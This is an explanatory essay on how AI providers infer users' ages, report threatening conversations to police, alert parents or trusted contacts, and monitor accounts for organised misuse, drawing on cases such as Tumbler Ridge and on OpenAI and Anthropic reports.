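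The right threshold depends on what the label does, so no single threshold is best for every use. If the label only hides gore, an adult misclassified as a minor loses little, and a cautious provider can set the threshold low. If it also blocks information the adult needs for work, the same error does more harm. For a feature only adults may use, such as erotica, missing a minor is the more serious mistake.

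### What changes for adults

To find minors, OpenAI also has to *profile* adults, which means using automated processing to evaluate or predict their personal traits or conduct. A cashier checking ages also looks at every customer, so examining everyone does not by itself break the norms of age checks. But the cashier sees a face that the customer shows to everybody in the shop, and has probably forgotten it by the evening. OpenAI's model uses a long private record and can go back to it repeatedly.

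In terms of contextual integrity, the login times stay with the same company but take on a new meaning. A login at 3.40 on a weekday afternoon used to show when someone opened ChatGPT, and now it is also evidence that the person may have just left school. Age is a fairly mild trait to infer, and most people would tell a provider theirs if asked, so the stronger objection is to the data used to infer it. OpenAI does at least show users their age category on the settings page, whereas users normally cannot see the scores a provider computes about violence or self-harm.

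OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, so the standard way to avoid the profiling is to give Persona a selfie or a document. However, according to OpenAI's help page, the "Verify age" option doesn't appear for accounts already identified as 18 or older. Adults whom the model has classified correctly therefore seem to have no way to opt out through settings, though the page gives an email address for objections.

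When the model mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult must give Persona an image of their face or an identity document to regain features they already had. The type of information, its recipient and the condition for sharing it all change. TechRadar quotes one user who called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies" and another who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

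Persona's deletion rule limits the damage a breach could do, and users are also protected because OpenAI never receives the image. But Persona also checks ages for Roblox, Substack and Reddit, according to Biometric Update, so one company handles faces from several unrelated services. Lueks and colleagues point out that an outside checker typically learns which service the person is trying to use. OpenAI also receives a date of birth from Persona, which is more reliable than one the user typed in.

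A selfie may also fail to establish a young adult's age. Lueks and colleagues cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which even the best facial algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. If errors for 19-year-olds are similar, some who fail the behavioural test will also fail the facial one and have to produce a document. The system's mistakes would then affect people nearest the age limit the most.

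Smaller companies may handle such data less carefully. The NYU Stern Center thinks OpenAI has good reasons to protect verification data, because regulators and the press are watching it. It is more worried about firms such as Character.AI, whose policy allowed it to share user data with advertising partners. Age checks would give such firms another valuable dataset and tempt them to sell access to it.

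### The case for inference

The argument for inferring age from behaviour is that most users never have to do anything. Universal document checks would require every adult to send a passport or licence, while inference requires this only of adults it mistakes for minors. In *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful it must be safe*, OpenAI calls its system "privacy-preserving". That is a reasonable description compared with universal document checks, but not compared with leaving users' data unanalysed.

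Document checks also exclude people without ID. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. Inferring age from behaviour works as well for them as for anyone else. It is also harder to fool than a single check, because an adult can show a passport for a child but cannot easily supply months of adult behaviour. Because it runs continuously, it may also detect when a child takes over a parent's account.

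Lueks and colleagues grant these advantages but still call age inference very invasive. Their main concern is how it changes a provider's incentives. The estimate probably improves with more data, so the provider has a reason to collect more, keep it longer and argue that it can't minimise what it holds. Services that people can use without an account have a reason to start requiring one. OpenAI says running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, and it can only learn this about signals it has collected.

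OpenAI's rule of defaulting to the teen experience when information is incomplete could disadvantage adults who protect their privacy. An adult who deletes chats and opens a new account every few months may leave the model with too little data to estimate their age. If OpenAI applies the rule, that adult is more likely to end up in the teen version than someone who lets the company keep everything. They would then have to accept the restrictions or submit a selfie to verify their age.

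Most people dislike age inference when someone explains it to them. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess age. About 38% were comfortable giving a face scan or voice print, and two-thirds were comfortable showing an official ID card. These answers need some caution, because people tend to accept document checks in principle but resist them in practice. In a British poll, large majorities supported age checks, but only 37% would show proof of their own age to use social media. People may also reject inference in a survey but never notice when a service uses it on them.

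### Alternatives and what they reveal

A provider that wants to know whether someone is over 18 needs only a yes or a no. Methods of finding out differ in how much else they reveal about the person, and to whom.

| Method | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age inference | Behaviour over time, to the provider | Little published evidence of accuracy; weak on new accounts |
| Document or face check | An ID or face, to the provider or an outside checker | Excludes people without documents; faces are a poor guide near 18 |
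| Self-declaration | A stated age, to the provider | Anyone can lie |
| Parental settings | The child's age or limits, on the child's device | Work only if a parent sets them up |
| Device-level age signal | Above or below the limit, to the provider | The provider has to trust the device |
| Cryptographic proof | Above the limit, to the provider; the issuer already knows the age | Complex; some versions let the issuer trace use |
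| Motion-based estimation | Above or below the limit, to the provider | Makes errors; an adult can hold the phone |

Lueks and colleagues rank on-device parental controls first. These reveal almost nothing to outsiders and can stop a child from installing tools that get around restrictions. But fewer than half of parents make full use of the controls on their children's phones, and the controls can harm young people, such as gay or transgender teenagers, who need information without their parents knowing. There is also little evidence that such tools work. An internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision features in its apps had little measurable effect on compulsive use.

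The second option is a signal from the device. The phone once reads an identity document or estimates age from a face, stores the result, and then sends services only whether the user is over or under the age limit. The document or photo never leaves the phone. An adult can still set up a phone and hand it to a child, and this gives Apple and Google even more power because they control most phones' operating systems.

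The third method is cryptographic proof. A bank or government office that already knows someone's age issues a digital credential, which the person stores in a wallet on their phone. When a service requests proof of age, the wallet produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that proves the holder has a valid credential for someone over 18 without revealing anything else in it. For full privacy, the issuer must be unable to see where people use their credentials, and services must be unable to tell that two proofs came from the same person. Simpler systems that issue batches of single-use tokens meet only the second condition.

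The argument for the ranking is sensible. Children can get around every method to some extent, so Lueks and colleagues would accept slightly less reliability in return for much less intrusion. They don't recommend inferring age from behaviour as a main method, but report a suggestion that it might work better as a trigger for a more precise check. OpenAI's system partly works this way, but it restricts the account before offering the check.

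A newer method, *A-GE* (Gharib, Cascone and Zizi, 2026), estimates whether someone is above an age limit from the tiny movements of a phone in their hand, without an identity document or a long history. The phone's motion sensors record a few seconds of data, software on the phone rejects recordings that are too still or too jerky, and a model classifies the rest. Only the result leaves the phone. The researchers, who work for the company that makes A-GE, trained and tuned it on 273 people and tested it on 359 others.

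With an age limit of 16, A-GE classified people correctly 89% of the time from one five-second recording, and its best configuration reached 93.8%. At a limit of 21, accuracy was about 77%. A-GE may also be less fair to women. In a balanced part of the test, it correctly classified 75% of adult women and 91% of adult men. Each group had only 32 people, so the gap could be partly chance, but if it is real, women would have to appeal more often.

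Motion data can reveal more than age. A separate model guessed people's gender from it with 73% accuracy, although its guesses at exact age were off by 8.5 years on average. The privacy risk is smaller while the recordings stay on the phone. A chatbot could use A-GE with a few seconds of motion data that the provider never sees, and Gharib and colleagues have published its errors. However, A-GE would not work on a desktop computer and could not detect an adult taking the test for a child.

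### More uses for the same label

OpenAI planned more than one use for its age estimates from the start. In 2025, it wrote that identifying a user as under 18 could lead it to involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* explains that the system was also preparation for an "adult mode" that would allow erotica. That mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Since August, OpenAI has also automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version of the chatbot built around learning, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

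On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a further use for age prediction. ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse if their recent chats show warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's plan to apply the same stricter limits "when we predict someone is under 18", even if the chats show no violent intent. Constantin reports that the limits cover practical information about weapons and security systems. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that they apply even if a question "appears harmless".

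In January, OpenAI used the label to protect teenagers from what ChatGPT might show them. The new limits also use it to protect other people from harm by teenagers, and they treat an estimated age like a warning sign in someone's own messages. Few users who read in January about filters for gore and role play would have expected this. It is a mild case of *function creep*, in which data or a system comes to be used beyond its original purpose in ways that people did not agree to or foresee.

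There is still a good case for the new limits. Many societies restrict teenagers' access to weapons without assessing whether each teenager is dangerous. A rule for all minors also means OpenAI doesn't have to judge each one's intentions, which would require reading their chats more closely. And the limits only make answers less detailed, which is much milder than a report to the police.

OpenAI is applying the rule to people it predicts are minors. A 19-year-old apprentice burglar alarm installer who is wrongly classed as a minor may not have minded losing violent role play, but now can't get help with work. Lueks and colleagues expect pressure to extend age limits to other subjects, and note that some countries already censor information about reproductive health and gender identity in the name of protecting children. Each new restriction gives wrongly classed adults another reason to send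 Persona images of their faces, even if the model misclassifies no more people than before.

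## When should a company report what a user wrote?

The new limits on weapons questions deny a teenager some information, but a referral to police can bring armed officers to a user's home. Providers largely decide for themselves when to report threats of violence. US law mostly permits such reports but doesn't require them, and Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report the threats they find, as The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out. OpenAI has publicly described its own rule several times, so readers can trace how it changed.

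### OpenAI's rule on referrals

In a long post about users in mental distress, *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI disclosed that it could report users to the police. The company said it routes the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

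OpenAI did not refer users who were at risk of harming themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported a week later that the company was still citing privacy as the reason. Cheon and colleagues recommend the same division between threats to others and self-harm. A better explanation than privacy is that the person under threat doesn't know about the chat and can't act on it, whereas the chatbot can offer help to a suicidal user. Privacy alone doesn't separate the two cases, because a plan to kill someone else is as private as a plan to kill oneself. Within weeks, OpenAI narrowed the exception, writing that it might involve the police in rare cases when a user under 18 was in acute distress.

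OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gives a fuller account of how a chat reaches the police:

1. Software flags an account or conversation, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on.
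3. Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured risk criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In August OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer such cases, and in April it wrote that it does. It also described its criteria as flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It did not list the criteria, so a user can't tell what would lead to a referral.

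The office worker who wrote "I could kill Daniel" named a target but no means or time. A reviewer could close the case without much thought if the rule required all three. Under the flexible rule, the reviewer has to judge from context, and the request for help with a message to HR would probably settle it. Flexible criteria catch people who keep their plans vague, but they also rely more on a reviewer's impression of a stranger.

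OpenAI must also work out which police force to contact. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online asked in 2025 whether the company would contact officers near the user or near its own headquarters, and noted that contacting officers near the user would require knowing the user's location. Cases made public since then show more than one route. In Brazil, the information went through the FBI and a national ministry. In Canada, OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with the police.

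### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is at most about one per million. But OpenAI now appears to refer users to the police more often than the authorities request their conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make more than 400 referrals in half a year. The comparison is rough, because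 the periods differ and a referral may itself lead to a request.

OpenAI seems to be stricter about disclosing data when the police request it than when it reports a user on its own initiative. In the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. It may have had no data to disclose for some of the other nine.

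OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it linked to news reports of two cases. One is the Brazilian case described below, and the other is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, probably the one in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In that article, a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded places she often visited. OpenAI reported him, the police arrested him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

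This case is good evidence that referrals can protect people. It doesn't help much in judging the flexible criteria, because the man named his target and gave a deadline, so OpenAI could have reported him under almost any rule. To judge those criteria, outsiders would need to know about the reports in which the user's intentions were unclear.

OpenAI may publish some of that information in 2027. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, the first covering July to December 2026. The report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country or the number of accounts banned. OpenAI also has not promised to count mistaken referrals.

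### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Its vice-president of global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

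About a dozen employees had read the flagged chats, which described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Next Web. Some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this debate.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured 27. The attack began at the family home and ended at the town's secondary school, and five of the dead were pupils. The attacker died by suicide. When the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, and shared that account with the police.

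Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. In a letter afterward, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. O'Leary also said that OpenAI would refer the June account to police if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient".

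In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". This suggests the work began before the shooting, although The Next Web presents the looser criteria as a response to it. If so, the banned account was already in OpenAI's records during that work, but O'Leary did not say whether anyone rechecked old cases. Doing so would have been sensible, but a provider can only recheck flagged conversations if it keeps them for a long time. That is a real argument for the long retention periods described earlier, at least for accounts banned over violence.

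British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. According to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, this is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, and families filed the first 37. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, among other costs. OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of any of the cases. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the company also refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations.

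Without the conversations, nobody outside the company and the police investigation can check the most important claims on either side.

| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Some reviewers recommended a report and leaders overruled them | *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by The Next Web; British Columbia | Reported and alleged; O'Leary's letter contains nothing about a disagreement |
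| ChatGPT gave guidance for the attack | An injured girl's family, in a separate Canadian lawsuit | Alleged; the chats are not public |
| One telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia | Alleged; nobody knows what the police would have done |
| OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria | O'Leary | The company's own assessment; outsiders can't check it |

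The Next Web argues that OpenAI's detection worked and only its judgement failed. That is true of the first account, but the company found the second one too late.

The judgement is harder to assess than the outcome makes it seem. OpenAI's threshold required a plan to be both credible and imminent. The attack was eight months away in June 2025, so the threat may well have been credible without being imminent. A rule that requires both will miss people who are serious but not ready to act. But OpenAI knows only in hindsight which of its bans mattered, and it has not published how many other users it banned that month for similar conversations. If there were ten, reporting them all would have been an easy decision, but if there were thousands, most of the reports would probably have sent police to people who were never going to hurt anyone.

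### Prompts without replies

A referral in Brazil shows the danger of not reporting. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo allegedly talked to ChatGPT over about two months about killing his eight-year-old son, and also about attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito de planejar matar* (2026) reports that investigators believe he looked up poisons and considered hiring a gunman. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, one day before he allegedly meant to act, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*.

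He spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child's life, and few people would object to it on privacy grounds. The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies is only one side's account, and the replies could also have been lost at the FBI or the ministry. But the complaint matters even if the accusation is right, because half a conversation can be very misleading. Suppose a user types "make him angrier", then "now he waits outside her house", then "what would he bring with him?" These messages look like preparations for an attack when read alone, but the replies might show that the user is writing a thriller.

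The chatbot's replies can also show whether it raised an idea first and the user only went along with it, whether it answered in character as part of a game, or whether it warned the user and got a calmer message back. They can count against the user too, for instance if the chatbot objected repeatedly and the user kept pressing. An investigator who has only the prompts can't tell these cases apart.

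OpenAI has itself argued that chat excerpts need context. PolitiFact reports that when Adam Raine's parents quoted his chats in their lawsuit, the company replied that they had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. A criminal suspect has at least as strong a claim to have their chats read in context.

A user's messages to a chatbot often depend on its replies for their meaning. In terms of contextual integrity, removing the replies changes the information type, even if every remaining word is accurate. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation because, the company explains, software can miss intent and nuance. The police need that context for the same reason, and they have more power over the user.

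Sending the whole conversation exposes more, since two months of chats may cover the user's health, debts and marriage as well as the threat. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to send both sides of every exchange that bears on the threat, and to withhold unrelated conversations but preserve them in case a court or the defence asks for them. The user would lose somewhat more privacy but have a much better chance of explaining what the messages meant.

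### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It sends the notice by email, text message, push notification or all three. These parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, and OpenAI says it tells them only what they need to know to support the teenager's safety.

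OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adults name a *trusted contact*, someone the company can notify when the user may need support. This alert differs from an alert to a parent mainly in who agrees to it. An adult would choose the contact in advance, while well, much as people name someone for a hospital to call. The transmission principle is then the user's own consent, which makes this the easiest of all these flows to defend. A parent's alert depends on a link that the parent set up to supervise the teenager, who may know about the link without ever having agreed to this particular message.

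Even an adult's consent can become outdated. The trusted contact may be a partner who has since become violent, or a friend the user no longer speaks to. Occasionally reminding users who their contact is, and making the contact easy to change, would address much of this problem with almost no loss of privacy. The contact should have to agree too, since a message that a friend may be suicidal puts a heavy responsibility on whoever receives it.

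The risk is greater when the danger is at home. If a teenager is afraid of a parent, as the girl in the earlier example might be, leaving her words out of the alert protects her only partly. A parent who learns that something is wrong may demand to see her phone, and the chat could still be on it.

In 2025 OpenAI was exploring a way for teenagers to choose their own emergency contact, "with parental oversight". That would help a teenager who finds it easier to talk to an aunt than to a father, but much less if the father could veto the choice. A parent is the wrong person to alert when a conversation shows any sign of abuse, so the reviewer should be able to withhold the alert and direct the child to a helpline or a child protection service.

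An alert can also fail to go out. One is sent only if the accounts are linked, the software detects the distress, and a reviewer agrees. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers it used to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was, and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in very long conversations. Underestimates like these would also be a problem for parental alerts, though OpenAI was not describing those. A parent who expects to hear from OpenAI may watch less closely, so a missed alert could leave a teenager worse off than having no alert system at all. The teenager would also have lost the same privacy, since the software scans conversations whether or not an alert goes out.

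### The therapist's duty to warn

British Columbia's main legal argument is a comparison with psychotherapy, based on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969 a student in Berkeley told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They detained him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

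The court held that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

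British Columbia alleges that one call could have prevented the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Perhaps it could have, but in the case the province cites, the psychologist did call the police and it achieved nothing.

Sharma stresses that no court has yet applied this kind of duty to an AI company. But the comparison between therapists and AI companies is somewhat persuasive. Either may learn of a threat that nobody else knows about, in a conversation the speaker expected to stay private, and may be able to report it with little burden to themselves. OpenAI, unlike most companies, also employs people to read such conversations and assess the danger.

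A therapist knows much more about a patient than OpenAI's reviewers know about a user. The therapist knows who the patient is, has usually taken a history, can hear whether a sentence is a joke, a fantasy or a plan, and can ask when something is unclear. The reviewers have text from someone they have never met, who may be writing a novel, testing the chatbot or using a relative's account. They may not know the user's real name or whether the supposed victim exists. A provider does have some advantages, including an exact record of what the user wrote and perhaps months of earlier chats. These help to show whether a threat is part of a pattern, but they are a poor substitute for talking to the user.

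The therapist also has more options between doing nothing and calling the police, such as scheduling an extra appointment, changing the treatment or calling the family. OpenAI usually bans a violent user, which keeps the user off ChatGPT but doesn't protect the potential victim, and the company loses whatever ability it had to see what the user was doing. It would similarly be hard to defend a therapist who dropped a patient for making threats and told nobody.

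A provider should need stronger evidence than a therapist does before it reports someone, because it has less chance of correcting a mistake. That evidence should mostly show that the threat is credible, and the provider need not wait until an attack is close. If a user names a real person, describes a workable plan and returns to it for weeks, a report is justified even if the date is months away. OpenAI's flexible criteria are in one respect broader than the duty California now places on therapists, because they allow a referral when the user has named no target. That makes sense for an attack on a school or a crowd, where there may be no single target to name, but an angry remark with no victim and no plan gives the provider very little evidence for a report.

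The lawsuits could also change how much companies monitor and report. British Columbia claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If courts accept this claim, a company that scans conversations and misses a threat could be worse off than one that never scanned them. Some providers might then report anything that could later embarrass them, and others might monitor less, regardless of how dangerous their users are.

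### Reporting more or reporting less

Supporters of more reporting argue that a missed report may lead to several deaths, whereas a mistaken one may lead to a frightening visit from the police. Sometimes only the provider has a warning. Some of OpenAI's reviewers reportedly wanted to act in June 2025 but could not because of the reporting threshold. Supporters can also point to a Florida case in which a man's specific threat led to a report and then to a sentence that keeps him under supervision.

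That argument assumes that a mistaken report does little harm, which is often untrue. Fifty-four days in custody is a severe penalty if the man in Brazil turns out to be innocent. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected other objections after the 2025 disclosure. Armed police with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse, and officers had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Someone could also pose as another person and type threats so that the police raid that person's home. A public defender worried that lawyers who use AI on criminal cases might have their queries reported. These were mostly social media reactions, not research, but the risks are plausible, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how often they occur.

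Critics also objected that the scope of reporting would grow, and within eight months it had, in a limited way. OpenAI's August 2025 rule covered imminent threats to others. By April 2026 the company had loosened its criteria and dropped the word "may", with a serious reason for each change. So far it has not extended police referrals to adults who talk about harming themselves.

Altman has said that conversations with ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy that people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The referral policy can be consistent with this, because therapists also break confidence when a patient is dangerous enough, although Al-Sibai treats the two as contradictory. But a patient can ask a therapist in advance when that would happen and get a clear answer. ChatGPT's users have been told that structured criteria exist, but they would need to see at least an outline of them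 to know how private their conversations are.

The best argument for a lower threshold would be evidence that the extra reports identify dangerous people. OpenAI could supply some of this evidence by asking the police what happened after each referral and publishing how many users the police already knew about, how many they arrested, and how many they visited and found to be no threat. The last figure would be an imperfect count of harmless users, because a visit may itself stop an attack. Even so, the results would give the public a first idea of how many harmless people the police visit for each person who was planning to hurt someone.

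## How are accounts watched for organised and dangerous misuse?

People who run frauds, hacking operations or propaganda campaigns may never write anything alarming in a single conversation, whereas the users OpenAI refers to the police usually have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to request price quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, but together they showed a plan to get around European trade controls by buying through other countries, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

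Sometimes the deception happens outside the chat. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk and believed they were talking to people.

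To catch operations like these, a provider has to keep conversations long enough to compare them, and compare accounts as well as messages. It therefore tries to find out more than what a user wrote, including whom they work with, where they connect from and which other accounts behave the same way.

### Linking accounts

*Account linking* means working out which accounts belong to the same person or group. Bans achieve little without it. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, so closing a single account would barely have slowed the work.

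Investigators link accounts through several kinds of data. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account matched one that hackers had reportedly used for phishing. Anthropic has traced logins to network addresses that a banned group of accounts also used, and noted how nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts paid. It also noticed a network of about 70 fake news sites because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. OpenAI (2025) connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

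Most of these signs are weak by themselves. Thousands of strangers may use the same VPN server (a relay that hides a user's location), and colleagues often share an office network and a company card. Even a correct link can affect people who did nothing dangerous. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, and eight contained only ordinary freelance work. In weapons cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to an operation, so all nine presumably lost access. That was probably right, since the team was small and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia. Under the same rule, a web designer who shares an office with a fraudster could also lose an account.

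### An investigation from first signal to ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out the usual order of an investigation: detect suspicious activity, work out what the people were doing, identify them if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share the findings. OpenAI took much the same steps in the case it describes in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

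The first signal was a set of AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI does not explain what drew its attention to the posts. It matched posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram to a group of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts' owners wrote prompts in Russian, asked for most of the comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian.

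The investigators then looked at what else those accounts had done. One user had written German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another had made logos for a dozen political channels and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian. The investigators could examine the institute's website without using private data. OpenAI sampled 36 articles there and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site had credited one article, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

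OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely came from Russia, and banned them. It does not list the data it relied on, but its description of the case implies that it used at least the following.

| Data about the users | What it showed | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and their language | They worked in Russian and wanted to conceal it | A paraphrase |
| Posts and logos they generated | Which public accounts and channels they supplied | Screenshots of public posts, with channel names |
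| Connection data | They used VPNs and were probably in Russia | Those two facts, without addresses |
| Requests over time | One of them followed a group of channels | A short description |

OpenAI named none of the operators. It also left out the names of a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, because it could not tell how they were connected to the Russian accounts. Most of the people it named were academics whose work or identity the site had used, and correcting the record probably helps them.

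The campaign had not achieved much. Most posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thinks the operation mattered more for having built a credible-looking institution that its owners could have expanded.

An exile who criticises the Kremlin might also write prompts in Russian, use a VPN and post about politics anonymously. The fake scholarship set this case apart and was the best evidence of wrongdoing, and anyone could see it on the website. OpenAI needed its users' private data to connect the website to particular accounts.

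### How much to publish about the people

Anthropic revealed more about individuals in its September report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It wrote that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates, and gave their province and the name of their school of engineering. It added that one had interned at a named security company and was interviewing for a job at another. It didn't name the students, but their classmates could probably identify them.

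Anthropic doesn't say how it learned about the interviews. People often prepare for interviews with a chatbot, so the detail may well come from a conversation about the student's career. The group had targeted about fifty organisations and taken citizens' records from a government agency, so Anthropic had ample reason to investigate its members and warn the victims. The job history suggests a link between student hackers and the security industry, but Anthropic could have reported that link without making one student so easy to recognise.

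It was much more careful in five cases about biology, where it withheld the countries, the institutions and the organisms or techniques that would identify the work. It explained that the users were working scientists, that it was not claiming they meant harm, and that naming them could put them at risk. Readers can still follow what happened in each case and why it worried the company.

### Classifiers for biology and hacking

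In both fields, a classifier can block an answer as well as flag a request. Anthropic's biological classifiers used to be fairly narrow, because tests showed that its 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer rule out such help from its current models, so on recent ones, such as Claude Fable 5, it restricts many *dual-use* questions, whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons.

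In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier also blocked every related exchange. Anthropic still opened an investigation, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. The company wanted to learn who was asking and how they had got access.

In two other cases, which involved toxins, the classifier let most of the work through, as designed. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects had largely medical aims. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users.

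That conclusion means the safeguard depends partly on who the user is. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic already limits its Mythos models to approved partners and expects to need "account and institutional signals" to check that biologists are legitimate. A scientist would presumably have to show who they are and where they work. This can let the provider study their questions less closely, but it also links every question to a verified name.

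### Exceptions for business customers

Many businesses have *zero data retention* contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after answering. These contracts conflict directly with cross-account monitoring. Anthropic has only partly relaxed its 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models. As of November, 30 days is still the default, but eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications for a limited time. The real-time classifiers run in every case.

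Under Anthropic's June policy, staff cannot by default read the business conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can read them if, for example, the software flags something. A log records each time they do, and they cannot alter it.

OpenAI keeps monitoring logs on business use for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. For some models, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exclusion if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI promises to tell the customer in writing beforehand, though this also warns customers who are misusing the model.

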